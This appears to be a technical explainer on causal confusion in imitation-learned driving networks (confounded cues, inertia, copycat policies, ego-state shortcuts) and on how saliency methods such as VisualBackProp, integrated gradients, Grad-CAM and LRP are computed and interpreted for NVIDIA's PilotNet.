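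### Why recorded drives don't expose the mistake

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the dashboard example, it looks like this:

previous scene and action → pedestrian in view → driver's action now

previous scene and action → dashboard light

The light and the driver's action are correlated in the log because they share a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder, and not because the light affects what the driver does. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the light is on now. The pedestrian is probably still in the road, so the driver is still braking.

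When the network drives, the previous action is its own instead of a human driver's. A pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake, but the brake light now shows only whether the network braked a moment ago, which doesn't indicate what a competent driver would do.

Engineers usually check a cloned network on held-out drives, which are recordings not used in training. The light predicts braking in those recordings too, because a human was driving and the light worked the same way. To expose the mistake, someone has to break the link between the light and braking, for example by switching the light on while nobody is braking. Network A would then brake, although the driver would not respond. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any policy matching the expert's response to every such intervention must have the correct causal graph.

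Statistical analysis of the log may not find the right causal graph either. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple simulated task, with the expert's previous action added to the inputs. The two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.65. Once they accounted for the previous state and action, each input added less than 0.03 bits, because the present state followed almost entirely from the past. They would have concluded from a standard test that none of the three inputs influenced the expert.

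### Tests with the previous action made visible

De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar, three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) and a simulated hopping robot to deliberately produce causal confusion. Expert programs that had already learned each task supplied the demonstrations. In the confounded version of a task, the cloned network could also see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit on the game screen. In the original version, the extra number was random noise and the screen had no digit.

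The networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations in both the original and confounded versions. Their scores in the original version approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but in the confounded version they needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, the network trained on the confounded version had lower held-out error than the one trained on the original, but it played worse.

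The networks had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, so displaying the last action must have caused the difference. But the experimenters added that cue, and a digit showing the last action is much easier to read than most cues in a driving log.

### Adding the car's past path

A driving experiment found the same pattern without a planted digit. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each network received the front camera image and an overhead view of the cars and pedestrians detected in it. For some networks, the overhead view also showed the car's own past path. The networks chose among nine actions, each combining left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop.

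In the closed-loop test, each network drove ten times at each of eight new locations. The game's software took over whenever the car was stuck or stationary for 30 seconds, and each takeover counted as an intervention.

| Overhead view | Past path shown | Held-out error | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
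| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

Wang and colleagues call the held-out error perplexity, but perplexity in the usual sense cannot be below 1. Their figures appear to be the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, adding the past path to the first version raised the typical probability from 37% to 43%. With the past path, the network predicted the expert's actions better but needed more than twice as many interventions.

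Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the expert's data, but it can't be overfitting in the ordinary sense, because the error on held-out data fell. De Haan and colleagues cite the result as strong evidence of causal confusion, since a car's recent path shows whether it was turning or slowing down. That is plausible, but nobody changed the path while holding the rest of the input fixed, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the network relied on the path.

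Extra information can also make driving worse for reasons other than causal confusion. When Wang and colleagues added a coarse road map to the first version, interventions rose to an average of 2.99 per 100 metres, although a map contains no record of past actions. The rate varied widely between runs, and the map did not reduce the held-out error. Only adding the past path improved prediction while making driving worse, as causal confusion should.

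### The inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues found a form of causal confusion involving the car's speed, which they call the inertia problem. Their network receives the speed because a still image alone isn't enough to decide whether to accelerate or brake. In the log, however, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, because it is waiting at a red light or behind another car. The network can therefore learn that zero speed means no throttle. After stopping at a red light, the car may then stay still when the light turns green.

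Researchers used NoCrash, a set of test drives through simulated towns with varying amounts of traffic, to measure how often cloned networks stop and fail to start again. They counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to use the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. Among networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and the network trained on 10 hours drove best in most conditions. The extra hours consisted mostly of the same common behaviour, so they strengthened the link the networks learned between standing still and staying still.

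Chance also affects which cues a network learns from the same driving log. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that were trained on the same log and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One collided with other cars more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in its way and ran out of time more often.

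As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output that estimates the car's speed from the image alone and shares its convolutional layers with the driving output. To estimate the speed, these layers have to pick up visual evidence such as the free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, which the driving output can then use too. The method needs no extra labels because the log already contains the speed.

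In a new town with new weather, it raised the share of successful drives from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. The training encourages the network to learn visual cues but does not penalise it for using the speed input.

Reducing inertia can cause crashes, because a car that moves off more readily is more likely to hit something. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, therefore counted both kinds of failure. Their system compresses an overhead view of the scene into 128 variables and keeps only those whose past values help predict the car's speed, a criterion called Granger causality. Two variables met it, and a small network predicts the speed from them. In simulation, the system had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions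 than earlier methods.

Granger causality is a test of prediction, and it identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the car's speed. A dashboard brake light could pass the test because the car usually slows down just after the light comes on.

### Copycat policies

A network that sees several recent frames can often infer the driver's last action and predict the next one fairly well by repeating it. At a red light, this rule is right on every frame except the one in which the driver pulls away, so a network that follows it will never pull away. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the last action, as they do in driving.

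Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned networks copy their past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, so a network needed at least two successive observations to tell how its robot was moving. After cloning the experts, they trained a small separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, this network predicted the clones' actions more accurately than the experts'. For the hopping robot, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. One cloned walking robot fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it. Some cloned running robots never started to move.

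The clones tended to score lower relative to the expert on tasks where their actions were more predictable. This correlation covers only six tasks, and it doesn't prove that copying caused the low scores. Better evidence came from removing the information that makes copying possible.

Wen and colleagues divided the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. They trained a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the features. They trained the encoder to make those predictions fail while keeping the information the decoder needs.

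Removing all information about the previous action would remove too much, because the correct action now is often the same one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action. The adversary then already has whatever the two actions share, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. Leaving out a further penalty on the total amount of information in the features, the encoder and decoder minimise:

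error in predicting the current action − α × (adversary's error in predicting the previous action)

The number α sets how much weight the adversary's error has.

With the full method, the hopping robot's score rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The running robot's score rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. A simulated humanoid improved only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963.

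An engineer who chose between networks by held-out error would have picked the wrong one. The hopping robot's policy with the adversary but without the information penalty had more than ten times the held-out error of plain cloning, but more than twice the score.

The method needs only recorded demonstrations, but someone must know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. It also gave no significant improvement when the inputs were images, as they are for a network that steers from a camera.

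### Planning from the car's own motion

Many driving networks receive both camera images and the ego state, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and sometimes recent path. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network with no camera input, to test how useful this information is by itself. Its 21 input numbers represent the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

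On nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, AD-MLP's planned positions over the next three seconds were on average 0.29 metres from where the human drove. VAD, a planner that used cameras as well as data on the car's own motion, had an error of 0.37 metres. With only the past path as input, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 metres, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 and adding the driving command reduced it to 0.29.

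The command itself contained information about the car's future path, since it was labelled "turn left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues describe AD-MLP as an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car.

Part of the explanation is that most of nuScenes is easy to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9% of it is straight driving. Predicting that the car will continue straight at its current speed gives an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres for UniAD, a camera-based planner, without ego state. Because a human driver had produced the past path, they also retrained AD-MLP without it, and its average error was still only 0.35 metres.

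AD-MLP's score shows that a planner can do well on this test without images. A planner with cameras might still use them, so Li and colleagues changed the inputs of a trained VAD planner one at a time.

| Change to VAD's input | Average error (m) | Plans that collide with an obstacle | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
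| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

The large errors from false speeds are to be expected, because where a car will be in three seconds depends on how fast it is going. The result for blank images is more worrying, because VAD's average error grew by only nine centimetres. The images did have some effect, since the share of plans that crossed the road edge rose by half when they were blank. But on mostly straight roads, VAD's planned path depended far more on the speed input. A saliency map could not have revealed this, because the speed isn't part of the image.

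The shortcut fails when the network has to drive. In the closed-loop tests of *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP completed only 1% of its drives. It also had the highest open-loop error there, because the recorded drives were more varied than those in nuScenes. Its earlier success was therefore due as much to the easy nuScenes recordings as to the open-loop method.

Closed-loop scores can also hide the wrong cues. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test. Across eight models, the test's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still, so a car with the inertia problem would score as comfortable. The test's default controller can also replace a network's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When it does, the score reveals little about the cues the network uses to steer.

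Some recent designs restrict how the ego state enters the network. Gagvani and colleagues built a planner that receives the car's past motion and intended route at a single point and combines them with the image before it proposes any path. When they varied the three inputs independently, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Route and past motion accounted for the remaining two-thirds without the image. These shares depend on the inputs chosen for the test, which covered three routes and only two past motions.

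### Searching for the right causes

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy is to train a network that can act on any set of causes, then find out by experiment which set is right. Suppose software has split the input into n separate factors. Each factor either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A list of ones and zeros, G, represents each graph. During training, the algorithm picks G at random for each example, blanks out the factors marked zero and gives the network G along with what is left:

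action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. After training, the same network can drive according to any graph.

The search can then use either the total reward from each run when the network drives with different graphs, or an expert's labels for the situations in which the graphs disagree most. In both cases, the algorithm weights each factor by how well the graphs that included it performed, so it doesn't have to try every graph. Trying them all would be impractical even in Pong, where 30 factors give about a billion possible graphs.

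In MountainCar and the hopping task, the search found the true causes within tens of runs, and performance came close to that of networks that had never seen the previous action. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. Asking the expert required far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. However, asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games.

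The method depends on separate factors. If one number mixes the pedestrian with the dashboard light, the search can't keep one and drop the other. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the factors in MountainCar, the results got worse. For the games, they used a second network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. A street scene contains far more than a game of Pong, and they left realistic driving to future work. Trial runs for driving would also have to take place in a simulator, because they put networks that rely on the wrong causes in control of the car.

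### Using the driver's gaze

A driver's eye movements offer another way to find the relevant parts of an image. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator. For each frame, their software makes a mask with bright spots around the places the person looked at in that frame and in those just before and after it. It also averages the absolute values of the network's last feature maps to make a map of where the network's activations are strong. Training then minimises:

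cloning loss + λ × (squared difference between the activation map and the gaze mask)

The gaze term has weight λ. The network learns to activate strongly where the person looked and weakly elsewhere. It needs the gaze data only during training.

Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL's scores averaged 13.0% higher than plain cloning's. When the screen also showed the previous action, the gain was 27.1%. In Q\*bert, for example, showing the previous action cut the plain clone's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it to 5,840. In the driving simulator, with 71 minutes of demonstrations, the gain was 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones. The much larger figures in the abstract, 179% and 76%, compare GABRIL's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods.

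Gaze helps more when the action is shown on screen, which suggests that it reduces causal confusion. It may help in the ordinary games for the same reason, or because it helps the network learn useful features from limited data.

The method assumes that where people look depends only on what matters for their decision. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since people can be distracted. They also didn't design GABRIL for the copycat problem. A gaze mask can suppress a digit in the corner of the screen, but the movement of the car ahead can also reveal the last action, and the mask may not suppress that cue because drivers have good reason to look at the car.

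The gaze term acts only on the feature maps, so the later layers can still use weak activations in places where the person didn't look. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present the activation maps, which highlight bicycles and oncoming cars, as explanations of the network's decisions. But training pushed the maps to resemble human gaze, so they would probably look sensible even if the driving commands depended on something else.

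## How a saliency map is computed from a steering network

NVIDIA's engineers made PilotNet's saliency maps with VisualBackProp, a method that Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues designed as a debugging tool for steering networks (*VisualBackProp*, 2016). It scores each part of the camera image using only the activations that the network has already computed to produce its steering command.

VisualBackProp uses a network's deep feature maps to filter its shallow ones. Bojarski and colleagues expect the deepest maps to hold the most relevant information, because each layer discards some of what doesn't matter to the output, but these maps are coarse. The shallow maps are sharp, but they also respond to much that has nothing to do with steering.

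### VisualBackProp step by step

The method takes each feature map after the ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. It then works backwards from the last convolutional layer:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, position by position, so that each layer has a single map.
2. Scale the deepest average up to the size of the map in the layer before it.
3. Multiply the two maps position by position to get a mask.
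4. Scale up the mask, multiply it by the average map of the next layer back, and repeat until the mask is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the final mask so that its values run from 0 to 1.

The scaling uses deconvolution, which copies each value over a patch as large as the filter that produced it and adds the copies where they overlap. Deconvolution layers usually have learned weights, but here every weight is 1 and every bias is 0, so the operation only spreads the values out.

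A one-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose the filters are two positions wide and move two positions at a time, so the copies don't overlap:

deep average: [0, 2]

scaled up: [0, 0, 2, 2]

shallow average: [5, 1, 3, 0]

product: [0, 0, 6, 0]

The strongest shallow activation, the 5, becomes zero because the deep map is zero there. The fourth position also ends at zero because the shallow map is inactive there, although the deep map is active. Only positions with some activity in every layer get a nonzero score.

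PilotNet's first three layers have filters five pixels wide that move two pixels at a time, so the copies do overlap. A deep average of [1, 2] would become [1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2]. The sizes of PilotNet's layers give the following sequence:

| Map to scale up | Filter and step | Size after scaling | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 18 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 3 × 20 | 3 × 20 |
| 3 × 20 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 5 × 22 | 5 × 22 |
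| 5 × 22 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 13 × 47 | 14 × 47 |
| 14 × 47 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 31 × 97 | 31 × 98 |
| 31 × 98 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 65 × 199 | 66 × 200 |

When the maps are scaled up, the last three come out a row or column short because the filters never reached the edge of the larger map. The software has to fill in the missing values. PilotNet's deepest map is only one row high, so all the vertical detail in its saliency map comes from the shallower layers.

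The final rescaling removes information about overall strength. The masks [0, 0, 6, 0] and [0, 0, 0.006, 0] both become [0, 0, 1, 0]. Brightness is therefore relative to the rest of the same image, and a frame that barely activated the network can look as vivid as any other.

### What the scores measure

To justify the method, Bojarski and colleagues treat the convolutional layers as a system of flows. Each pixel sends its value along its connections, the weights amplify or reduce the flow, and the biases remove some of it at each node. A path runs from a pixel through one node in each layer to the last convolutional layer. They prove that VisualBackProp gives a pixel X the score

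score(X) = c · x · Σ_P Π_v a_v

Here x is the pixel's value, a_v is the activation of node v, and c is a constant that is the same for every pixel. The score is proportional to x times a sum over all paths P that start at X, where each path contributes the product of its nodes' activations. The proof follows the algorithm's steps, in which multiplying the maps multiplies the activations along each path, and averaging the maps and adding overlapping copies sums over the paths. The factor x belongs in the formula only if the last mask is also multiplied by the image, which the published steps leave unclear.

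The formula contains no weights or biases. Bojarski and colleagues also define a fuller measure of contribution, which does:

contribution(X) = x · Σ_P Π_v w_v · a_v / (a_v + b_v)

Here w_v is the weight of the connection through which the path enters node v, and b_v is the amount the bias removes from the node's input. The fraction a_v / (a_v + b_v) is the share of the input that remains.

Suppose two pixels, each with a value of 2, feed a single node through weights of 2 and 0.5. The node receives 4 + 1 = 5, and a bias of −1 brings its activation to 4. By the fuller measure, the first pixel contributes 2 × 2 × 4/5 = 3.2 and the second 2 × 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.8, which sum to the activation. VisualBackProp gives both pixels 2 × 4 = 8. It would also give a positive score to a pixel with a negative weight, even though that pixel reduces the node's activation.

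Bojarski and colleagues argue that the two measures are close in practice when the filters are small, because each node then has few connections and each pixel has few paths. They suggest that both may rank pixels in nearly the same order, but leave this for future work. The argument is weak for PilotNet, because its layer sizes give an average of about 290 billion paths per input value if every node is active. The example above also shows that the measures can differ with only one path per pixel.

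Both measures also stop at the last convolutional layer, before the fully connected layers, so they describe what activated that convolutional layer and not what determined the steering command. If an engineer reversed the sign of all the weights and the bias in PilotNet's output layer, the car would steer right wherever it had steered left, but VisualBackProp would produce the same maps. Yet in their 2017 paper on PilotNet's maps, Bojarski and colleagues describe the mask as showing the regions that contribute most to the network's output.

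### Gradients and integrated gradients

Several other methods start from the steering command. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the command would change for a small change in each pixel. It is computed as in training, but for changes to the pixels instead of the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to explain networks that classify images. They took the absolute value at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels if the image was in colour. The whole map needs only one backward pass through the network.

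The gradient can be zero for a feature that affects steering. Suppose a network steers more sharply as a lane line gets brighter, but only up to a brightness of 1. At a brightness of 2, a small change in brightness doesn't change the steering command, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the line would change the command.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and define the score of pixel i as

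scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. In practice, software fades the image in from black in 20 to 300 steps and computes the gradient at each step. It averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. If PilotNet's command is −0.020 for the image and −0.002 for a black one, the scores add up to −0.018.

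Choosing a baseline is harder for steering than for classification. A black image is a natural baseline for an object classifier, because it contains no object and its score is close to zero. In steering, zero is the command to go straight, and a network may not give that command for a black image. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone explaining a numerical prediction should choose the reference value deliberately. Its example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900. If the reference is a price of zero, each bidder gets about half the credit, but if it is a reserve price of 1,000, only the higher bidder gets any. Similarly, the lane lines might explain why a car steers at −0.020 instead of going straight, while a parked car might explain why it steers at −0.020 instead of −0.018.

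Integrated gradients measure how much each input contributes to the output, whereas a plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, so two correctly computed maps of the same network can highlight different regions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an example with two inputs. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients for x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 6 when both inputs are 4, but 2.5 and 3.5 when both are 1.5. The ranking reverses, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no saliency map can both fully account for the output and depend only on how the network behaves near the current input.

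### Grad-CAM

Like VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM combines feature maps, but it weights each map by its effect on the output. For each feature map Aᵏ in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the output y over all Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Grad-CAM's weights come from the gradient of the network's output, so they include the effect of the fully connected layers. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a steering network has two feature maps, [0, 4] and [4, 0], with Grad-CAM weights of +0.001 and −0.002. The weighted sum is [−0.008, 0.004], and the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, giving [0, 0.004]. VisualBackProp takes a plain average of the maps, [2, 2], which treats the two positions alike.

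Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU for classifiers, to keep only the evidence in favour of a class. If y is PilotNet's 1/r, which is positive for right turns, the ReLU keeps only the regions that push the steering to the right. Reversing the sign of the gradient gives a map of the regions that push it to the left, which is [0.008, 0] in this example. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same reversal to find the parts of an image that count against a class.

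Grad-CAM's map is only as fine as the layer it uses, so for PilotNet's last convolutional layer it would be a strip of 18 columns. An earlier layer would give a finer map, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers distinguished less well between classes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output value and divides it among the nodes of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the rule for passing relevance R from node j to node i in the layer before it:

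Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ + ε · sign(Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of node i times the weight of its connection to node j. When ε is zero, node i receives a share of j's relevance proportional to zᵢⱼ. The node in the earlier example received 4 from one pixel and 1 from the other, so if its relevance is −0.010, the pixels get −0.008 and −0.002. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share assigned to the biases.

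The constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero when positive and negative inputs cancel, but some relevance is lost as a result. Bojarski and colleagues compared VisualBackProp with LRP at ε = 100. At that setting, a node with a total input of 5 passes on less than 5% of its relevance, while a node with a total input of 500 passes on 83%. A large ε therefore favours nodes with large total inputs. VisualBackProp also favours strong activations, which may be one reason the two methods' maps looked so similar.

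Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. VisualBackProp can too. If you multiply one feature map by ten and divide the weights that connect it to the next layer by ten, the averaged map changes but the steering output stays the same.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and watched how the output changed. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that fills the square with random pixels. If covering the left lane line changes a steering command from −0.020 to −0.012, the line's score is the first value minus the second, −0.008, which means the line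 shifted the steering to the left.

Each covered patch requires another run of the network. Dividing PilotNet's 66 × 200 image into patches of 11 × 10 pixels would take 120 extra runs per frame. The method can also miss a feature that has a substitute. If a network can steer by either lane line, covering one may not change the steering. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a region's effect over every combination of the other regions. They would give each line half the credit. According to Letzgus and colleagues, calculating them exactly is impractical for most problems with more than 15 or 20 inputs.

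Occlusion tests reliance more directly than a calculation on an unchanged image, because it measures how the command changes when part of the image is covered. However, the command may change because the network never saw a grey square in training. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as a reference for judging other maps of an image classifier. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was only 0.254, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. The methods they tested that didn't use Grad-CAM scored 0.168 to 0.220.

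### Attention built into the network

Engineers can also design a network that assigns importance to image locations as part of its own computation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network of this kind. Like PilotNet, it has five convolutional layers and predicts 1/r. The last layer describes the image as a grid of 10 × 20 locations with 64 numbers each. A recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier frames, gives each location i a value sᵢ and converts these values into weights:

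αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each location's 64 numbers by that location's weight before using them to steer, so a location with a weight near zero has almost no influence through this route. Later layers may still make little use of the numbers from a location with a large weight. Kim and Canny noticed, for example, that their network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often appear.

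They therefore added an occlusion test. Their software groups the highly weighted locations into blobs, blanks out the pixels of each blob in turn and measures how much worse the steering prediction gets. If blanking out a blob makes no difference, the software removes that blob from the map. Built-in attention can't explain a network that was trained without it, so it was not an option for the existing PilotNet. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) contrast built-in attention with VisualBackProp, which they call a "computationally efficient heuristic" for networks that are already trained.

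### Scores for left and right

In an object classifier, a positive score is usually evidence for the object. In PilotNet, a region's contribution is positive if it moved the steering command to the right of the reference value and negative if it moved the command to the left. The sign does not indicate how important the region is or whether the steering is correct.

Suppose PilotNet steers at −0.020 in a left-hand bend, the reference is zero, and the left and right lane lines score −0.028 and +0.008. A map that kept only positive scores would highlight only the right line, even though the car is turning left. A map of absolute values would highlight both lines but would not show that their contributions have opposite signs. On a straight road, the lines might score −0.010 and +0.010, which add up to zero, but removing either line could send the car off course. Because positive and negative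 contributions can offset each other, *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, ranks features by absolute value when the output is a number.

A positive value in a plain gradient map means that brightening the pixel would move the steering to the right. As Samek and colleagues point out, the gradient doesn't directly show whether a region counts for or against the present output. VisualBackProp gives no direction, because activations are never negative after the ReLU. Some methods lose the direction in a final step. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) computes separate Grad-CAM maps for the two coordinates of a planned path, then squares and adds them, so the combined map doesn't show which way a region moves the path.

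A score's sign is separate from the side of the image it lies on. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, applied integrated gradients to versions of PilotNet on Australian highways, where cars drive on the left. They averaged the maps over a random set of test images and calculated the share of saliency to the left of the lane, inside it and to its right.

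| Training | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US roads | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Mirrored US roads | 75.0% | 21% | 4.4% |
| Mirrored US roads, then Australian roads | 53.4% | 27% | 19.2% |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret a larger share on the left as better adaptation to left-hand traffic. But the network with the largest share there made the worst steering predictions, with a mean squared error of 930, compared with 3.5 for the network that also trained on Australian roads. A high share on the left doesn't mean that the network steers left or uses the left lane line correctly. The shares also leave out the sky, trees and other surroundings, where all four networks in the study had some saliency.

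### Speed

Bojarski and colleagues designed VisualBackProp to need less computation than the network's forward pass, so that engineers could use it during training and while the car was driving. They timed it and LRP on two steering networks with ten convolutional layers each, using a GeForce GTX 970M graphics chip. VisualBackProp took an average of 2.0 milliseconds per map and LRP took 24.6, about 12 times as long.

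The first PilotNet processed 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. At the measured speeds, LRP would take about three-quarters of that time and VisualBackProp 6%, although the times would differ on the car's computer. VisualBackProp is fast because it first reduces each layer to one map. For a network of PilotNet's size, the averaging, scaling and multiplying take roughly 220,000 operations, less than 1% of the 27 million connections in a forward pass.

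Bojarski and colleagues chose LRP for the comparison because Samek and colleagues had found that it explained image classifiers better than gradients or an older method based on deconvolution. Bojarski and colleagues' evidence that VisualBackProp gives similar results is a set of example images. They wrote that no standard measure of a map's quality existed, but Samek and colleagues had already proposed a measure that scrambles the highest-scoring regions first and records how quickly the network's output falls.

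The speed allowed NVIDIA to show the maps live in its test car. A monitor displayed the camera image with a green rectangle around the part that PilotNet received. Below that image, the monitor showed the same view with the salient regions highlighted.

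## What the maps highlighted, and the first tests of whether it steered the car

The maps on NVIDIA's monitor mostly highlighted things that a human driver would also steer by. Bojarski and colleagues show several examples in their 2017 paper on PilotNet's maps. On a road with painted lanes, the map highlighted the solid and dashed lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without lane markings, it highlighted the parked cars, which showed where the edge of the road was. In another example, it highlighted the grass along the roadside. PilotNet had learned this without labels for lines, cars or grass, since steering was its only training signal.

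### The crosswalk and the construction vehicle

The crosswalk is dark in the saliency map, which fits what PilotNet had to learn. Its training frames came from stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. A driver staying in a lane steers the same way with or without a crosswalk, so the crosswalk lines didn't help predict the steering.

The crosswalk must have been lost in the shallower layers, which supply all the vertical detail in PilotNet's maps. Their filters apparently responded less to lines running across the road. They may still have responded weakly to the crosswalk, because a region that looks dark after rescaling can have had some activation.

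One map from the test car highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle on the right. As far as Bojarski and colleagues knew, the training data contained no such vehicle, at least not in that position. They concluded that PilotNet had learned to recognise unusual types of vehicle, as well as subtle features such as bushes lining the road.

That conclusion goes beyond what the map shows, which is only that the network's filters were active where the vehicle stood. Filters that respond to any solid object at the edge of the road, or to the dark line where an object meets the ground, would produce the same highlight. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) make a similar objection in *Driving the Wrong Way*, arguing that saliency methods in general show where in the image a network focuses but not what it has learned to represent.

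The published maps are also selected examples. In their 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues show four more, including one of a busy junction that highlights the lane lines but not the crosswalk. They don't report how often a map highlighted something irrelevant to steering.

### Maps from the Udacity drives

Bojarski and colleagues also tried VisualBackProp on public recordings released by Udacity, an online education company. They trained two networks to predict the steering wheel angle from the centre camera's greyscale images, using 190,000 images for training and another 20,000 for testing. One network's images covered about twice as much of the scene vertically as the other's.

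Training lasted 32 epochs, or passes through the data. Bojarski and colleagues made maps of the same image after 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4, 16 and 32 epochs, and the highlights gradually settled on the lane markings. The maps therefore depended at least partly on what the network had learned, not only on the contrast in the image.

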